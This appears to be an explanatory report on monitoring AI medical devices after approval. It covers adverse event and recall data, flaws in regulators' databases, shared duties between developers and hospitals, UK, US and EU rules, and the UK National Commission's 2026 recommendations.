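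Forty of the 691 devices had been recalled, for a total of 113 recalls, about three-quarters of them for software problems. Among devices with adverse event reports, 39% had been recalled, compared with 4% of the others. The reports may have reflected real faults, or widely used devices may get both more reports and more recalls.

*From model failure to system harm* cites figures for 266 reports about AI devices, dated from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Errors that someone catches are presumably more common than errors that hurt people, so the low share of near misses suggests that few of them reach the database. However, two-thirds of the reports described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and another reader might have classed some of those as near misses.

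A wrong result from an algorithm was the main problem in only 25 of the 266 reports. One mammography device accounted for 184, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, while hospitals and other facilities that used the devices filed 11.

The total also depends heavily on which products count as AI. The 266 exclude five products that appeared on published lists of AI devices, because nothing in their documents confirmed that they used machine learning. A search for one of them returned 11,848 results.

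### Four faults in the databases

Ong and colleagues explain why such counts are difficult. The group includes an MHRA employee and several of Liu's former Birmingham colleagues, but not Liu. They drew on their own reviews and a survey of 20 regulators' databases as of May 2025.

First, the databases are hard to search. Many require a product code or registration number, and the same product may have a different name in another country. Second, most don't label devices as AI. The FDA keeps a separate list by hand, but Ong and colleagues doubt that every device on it belongs there. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to call its product AI, and that choice may depend on what appeals to investors.

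Third, much of the information is not public. Some regulators have no open database, and the UK's register of devices doesn't give product names. Fourth, approvals, incidents and recalls are usually in separate databases with different formats, which makes it hard to follow a device from approval to withdrawal. The team tried sorting adverse event reports with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

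They compare the result to driving in severe fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but may not see anything smaller. They propose standard labels for AI, a minimum set of public data on every device, and identifiers that track a product across countries and versions. Later, regulators could analyse their databases together without sharing raw data.

Two of the authors work for Hardian Health, which is developing a search tool for regulators' records and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Liu has also received consultancy fees from the company, as she declared in the database protocol. The faults are still easy to check, and anyone who tries to look up a product by name in the UK register will run into one. But better databases would only help with reports that someone has filed, so they wouldn't reveal a missed fracture if nobody noticed the error or blamed it on the software.

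### What a small number of reports means

Of the 691 devices, 655 had no matching reports. Whether this suggests they are safe depends on how likely a harm is to be reported. If each harm had a 5% chance of being reported, as in the fracture example, a device that had harmed 20 patients would have no reports about 36% of the time.

A device may have no incident reports because hospitals hardly use it, because human checks catch its errors, or because it works well, so a clean record does not prove that reporting has failed either. Newer devices have also had less time to accumulate reports. Of the devices cleared since 2021, 2.0% had reports, compared with 7.1% of the older ones.

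An independent count of errors would help separate these explanations. A hospital could audit its cases for harmful misses and check how many of them staff had reported. If the audit found 20 and the regulator had heard about one, reporting at that hospital would be poor. If a thorough audit found none, the lack of reports would be reassuring.

Reports can't provide a rate of harm because nobody knows how many harms went unreported, and the databases don't record how many patients each device assessed. A rise in reports could mean that the device got worse, that more hospitals bought it, or that a training session taught staff how to report.

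Slow drift is even harder to detect from incident reports. If a device's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, it misses twice as many fractures, but each miss looks like the ones staff already expect. In the Scottish mammography study, the software upgrade showed up as a jump in the monthly recall rate. A doctor looking at any one of those mammograms would have had no reason to report an incident.

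### Failures that only a report reveals

Reports are better at revealing problems that nobody thought to measure. Five of the 266 concerned a consumer heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms. Its users were having heart attacks, but it showed a normal rhythm, and at least one user put off seeking help because of that result. The device can't detect heart attacks, and a person's rhythm can stay normal during one, so its output may well have been correct. All five results could count as correct in an audit of how well the monitor detects irregular rhythms.

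The manufacturer attributed these cases to user error. That may be accurate, but it doesn't make them less important for safety. Only 18 of the 266 reports concerned how people used a device, but 10 of those 18 involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 about problems with the device itself. Part of the difference may be because people seldom report misuse that hurt nobody.

In another case, a person planning radiotherapy from home on a small laptop screen seems to have moved the treatment target with an accidental click. The later review missed the mistake, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. One report like this is enough for a manufacturer to consider changing the software, even if nobody knows how often such errors happen.

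A report may be wrong or impossible to check. Someone claimed anonymously that insulin-dosing software was lowering patients' blood sugar too fast, and linked this to a death. The report gave no details of specific incidents, and the manufacturer couldn't confirm them.

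## Who must act once a device is in use

Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share the work of monitoring, because neither can do it alone. The developer can change the model but doesn't see what happens to the patients. The hospital knows its patients and workflow but can change only how staff use the device.

Liu and colleagues call this a joint responsibility. Much of it consists of passing on information that the other side lacks:

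| Who provides it | Who receives it | What they provide | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hospital | A way to run the device on local cases | The hospital can test it without seeing the code |
| Developer | Hospital | A description of the training and test data | It may show that some kinds of patient were rare in the data |
| Developer | Hospital | Notice of updates, ideally with reasons | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
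| Hospital | Developer | Audit findings, including errors | The developer can look for the cause and correct the model |
| Whoever audits the device | Regulator | Errors, including near misses | Other hospitals may have the same problem |

Hospital staff who don't understand the software may blame it for every mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore want auditors to separate errors a hospital can prevent, such as those caused by badly taken images, from errors caused by the model.

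Liu and colleagues leave open who should do the audit. It takes clinical and computing skills that medical schools don't usually teach together, so hospitals would have to train people. Liu and colleagues cite a recommendation from the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI regularly. They also note concerns in the UK and Australia that few clinicians have the training.

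Responsibility for monitoring is separate from legal liability, which determines who has to compensate a patient. Liu and colleagues say that hospitals are accountable for choosing to use a device and that an audit helps them show this. They don't propose a rule for who should pay compensation. The law firm Browne Jacobson points out in *AI in healthcare* that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient would have to bring a claim against a person or an organisation.

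### What the Birmingham group told Parliament

In November 2022, the AI and Digital Healthcare Group of University Hospitals Birmingham/University of Birmingham sent written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into how the UK governs AI. The group recommended the medical algorithmic audit, but the submission lists no individual authors, so it can't be credited to Liu.

The group wrote that oversight after approval was weak in the UK, which still needed to agree who was responsible for post-market surveillance and how to do it. Staff and patients could report problems to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, but it wasn't designed with AI in mind, and few people understood what counted as an adverse event. The MHRA had planned its staffing around devices that don't change, and many of its experts had left.

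Hospitals also lacked time. The group had carried out medical algorithmic audits in the NHS and found them valuable but demanding. It compared monitoring to the work of the ground crew that keeps an airline's planes safe, and argued that the NHS should budget for it in the same way. The submission includes no estimate of how many hours an audit takes, which a hospital manager would need to know before agreeing to one.

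The group also warned that no single body was accountable for health equity. Several regulators might consider whether a device works worse for some patients, but each could assume that another was checking. Even so, the group opposed a new AI regulator, because it would duplicate work and some products might be covered by neither it nor the existing bodies. The group wanted more money for the existing regulators, a check of each new device in the local setting before full use, and a clearer division of responsibility between manufacturer and user.

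### What the law requires now

The law has since become stricter for manufacturers. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must actively collect data on a device throughout its lifetime. They must report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about them, or sooner for the most serious, and report any significant rise in less serious incidents.

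These regulations don't require hospitals to measure a device's accuracy. Hospitals answer to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers, and doctors and nurses answer to their own professional regulators. Radiology departments must now keep a list of the AI software they use, but the list doesn't show whether the software still works.

In March 2025 the government accepted a recommendation that manufacturers should work with hospitals before deployment to show that a device is likely to perform safely there, though accepting a recommendation doesn't create a legal duty. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports this as one of 15 recommendations the government accepted from the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert advisory body.

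US hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance since May 2021. The EU's AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and tell the supplier about risks. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

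### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework for the UK. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer an open call usually have an interest in the subject, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

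Patient Safety Learning reports that respondents broadly wanted shared responsibility, with each person and institution knowing their own part. But they disagreed about whether the clinician, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable when something goes wrong.

The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The Commission wants AI medical devices to be monitored continuously for as long as they are in use, instead of relying on a single approval. It also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.

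Under the proposals described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for telling the regulator when performance declines. Those that broke the law could face fines. The Commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme.

The paper raises the concern that some AI products whose makers have declared them Class I, the lowest risk class, may need more oversight before anyone uses them. Until they get it, monitoring in use could be the first independent check on them.

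Under staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers, a new model would first be used under close supervision, and the manufacturer would collect evidence from that use before receiving fuller authorisation. The early sites could be healthcare providers that have shown they are ready to use AI safely.

The Commission recommends that manufacturers and healthcare providers share responsibility through contracts that set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. It hopes this will keep frontline staff from bearing all the responsibility after deployment. Health departments would also develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for a device and put the necessary controls in place.

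On 6 October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations. Its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out initial priorities and next steps. Hospitals and manufacturers don't yet have new legal duties as a result.

### Liu's role and the AI Airlock

The Commission's proposals resemble Liu's, and its chair, Alastair Denniston, co-wrote the 2022 audit paper with her. But MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) does not list Liu as a member. Microsoft AI, where she works, and the University of Birmingham both had representatives in the working groups that supported the Commission. The document lists only the organisations in those groups, so it doesn't show whether Liu took part.

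The resemblance isn't good evidence of her influence, because many others were also asking for continuous monitoring. The Birmingham group stated in 2022 that the MHRA had cited the medical algorithmic audit, which is more direct evidence that regulators had already noticed her work.

Liu sits on the board of the AI Airlock, where companies work with the MHRA on regulatory problems using real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* states that the Airlock's results informed the Commission, but it does not describe Liu's contribution.

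The second phase ended in May 2026. It covered seven technologies, including tools for taking clinical notes, diagnosing cancer and detecting eye disease. One of its three subjects was how to monitor devices and manage updates safely, including through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer gets advance approval for certain changes and for how it will test them. Such plans could make updates more frequent, which would make it more important to tell hospitals when a device changes.

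The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately reproduce performance in real use, and that manufacturers should design their monitoring from the start. This agrees with Liu's main argument, but the programme is small and she sits on its board, so the report isn't fully independent support.

Phase 3 opened for applications on 6 October 2026 and will concentrate on post-market surveillance and oversight throughout a device's life. Both academics and manufacturers can apply. Multi-year funding will allow longer tests, which should help with problems, such as performance drift, that can take months to appear.

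### A scanner update that nobody checked

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for fractures on X-rays. The company that made the X-ray machine updates its software, and the images change slightly. The AI starts to miss more fractures. Nobody has told the AI supplier about the update, and the hospital isn't measuring the AI's accuracy.

Under joint responsibility, the hospital should have been checking the device and should have told the supplier about the change. The supplier is also partly responsible if it never explained which machines and software versions it had tested, or never asked to be told about updates. The X-ray machine's manufacturer made the change that caused the problem, but Liu and colleagues don't give makers of other equipment a task. They divide the work between the AI's developers and the people who use the AI or decide on its use.

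The surveillance law might not help quickly either. The AI supplier has to look for problems, but it may have no data from this hospital. Its time limit for reporting a serious incident starts only when it learns of one. The radiographers may know about the update without realising that it could affect the AI.

The strongest objection to sharing the duty is that everyone involved can reasonably say someone else should have noticed. The Birmingham group had already asked for a clearer boundary between manufacturer and user. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, accepts that the work has to be shared but wants clear lines of accountability.

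The contracts the Commission recommends could provide them by assigning each task to one party. In this case the hospital is the obvious party to pass on news of the update, because it deals with both suppliers. Its contract with the X-ray company could require the company to give notice before any update, and its contract with the AI supplier could require the hospital to forward that notice. The AI supplier could then have a fixed time to say whether it had tested the new version.

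Someone would still have to check the device once it is in use. If the supplier receives the device's outputs, it could watch for a sudden change in how many X-rays the AI flags. If it doesn't, the hospital would have to do this. A contract that says only that both sides will "monitor performance" would leave it unclear which of them must act.

Patients don't sign the contract, so even a clear one wouldn't settle every claim from an injured patient. The Commission separately recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring health organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

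### Can hospitals afford it?

A small hospital may have nobody who can do this work. Suppose a hospital has 20 AI devices, and a clinician reviews 100 cases from each device every month, at three minutes a case. That takes 100 hours a month, not counting the time to analyse the results or fix problems. A smaller hospital with as many devices would need the same hours from fewer staff, and would take longer to collect enough cases of a rare disease.

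Jennifer Dixon, who was a member of the Commission and runs the Health Foundation, a health policy charity, said in the MHRA announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI at the scale now needed. The commissioners had also discussed whether healthcare providers could do the monitoring, according to MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*. A readiness toolbox would show a hospital what it lacks, but wouldn't supply any missing staff.

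One reply is to monitor devices in proportion to their risk. If the hospital reviewed its four riskiest devices every month and the other 16 every three months, the work would fall from 100 hours a month to about 47. But a lower-risk device could deteriorate for up to three months before its next review. Hospitals would also have to set the risk levels themselves, since the risk depends on how they use each device.

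Some checks, such as the monthly recall counts that exposed the Scottish software upgrade, also take much less work than reviewing cases. A supplier could do these counts for many small hospitals at once if they agreed to share the data. Each hospital would still need to review some cases, because counts don't show whether the device is flagging the right patients.

### Can monitoring delay useful tools?

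Extra requirements can also harm patients by keeping a good device out of use. If a device would catch four fractures a month that doctors miss, a six-month delay for more local testing would mean 24 missed fractures. This is a stronger argument against long tests before deployment than against monitoring afterwards, which can happen while patients benefit from the device.

Manufacturers still have to pay for the monitoring. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating AI throughout its life creates barriers for new companies and concentrates the market. A start-up with three customers can't spread the cost of a monitoring team over hundreds of hospitals, as a large company can.

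The manufacturers quoted in the MHRA announcement were more positive. The Association of British HealthTech Industries, a trade body, welcomed regulation throughout a device's life but wanted it to be proportionate and predictable. Philips, which makes medical equipment, said that evidence from real use could improve products and show their value as well as detect risks. The MHRA published these among supportive comments on the report, so they probably don't represent the industry's strongest objections.

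Staged authorisation is the Commission's main answer to delay. Patients could get a promising device earlier, and the manufacturer would collect some of the evidence during supervised use. This is reasonable only if the supervision happens, which depends on the same scarce staff.

It could also be misleading if the early sites were mostly large, well-equipped hospitals. A device might work well there but fail in a small hospital with older scanners and nobody to check it. By Liu's argument, results from the first sites can't replace checks at later ones, and the hospitals that most need those checks may be the least able to do them.
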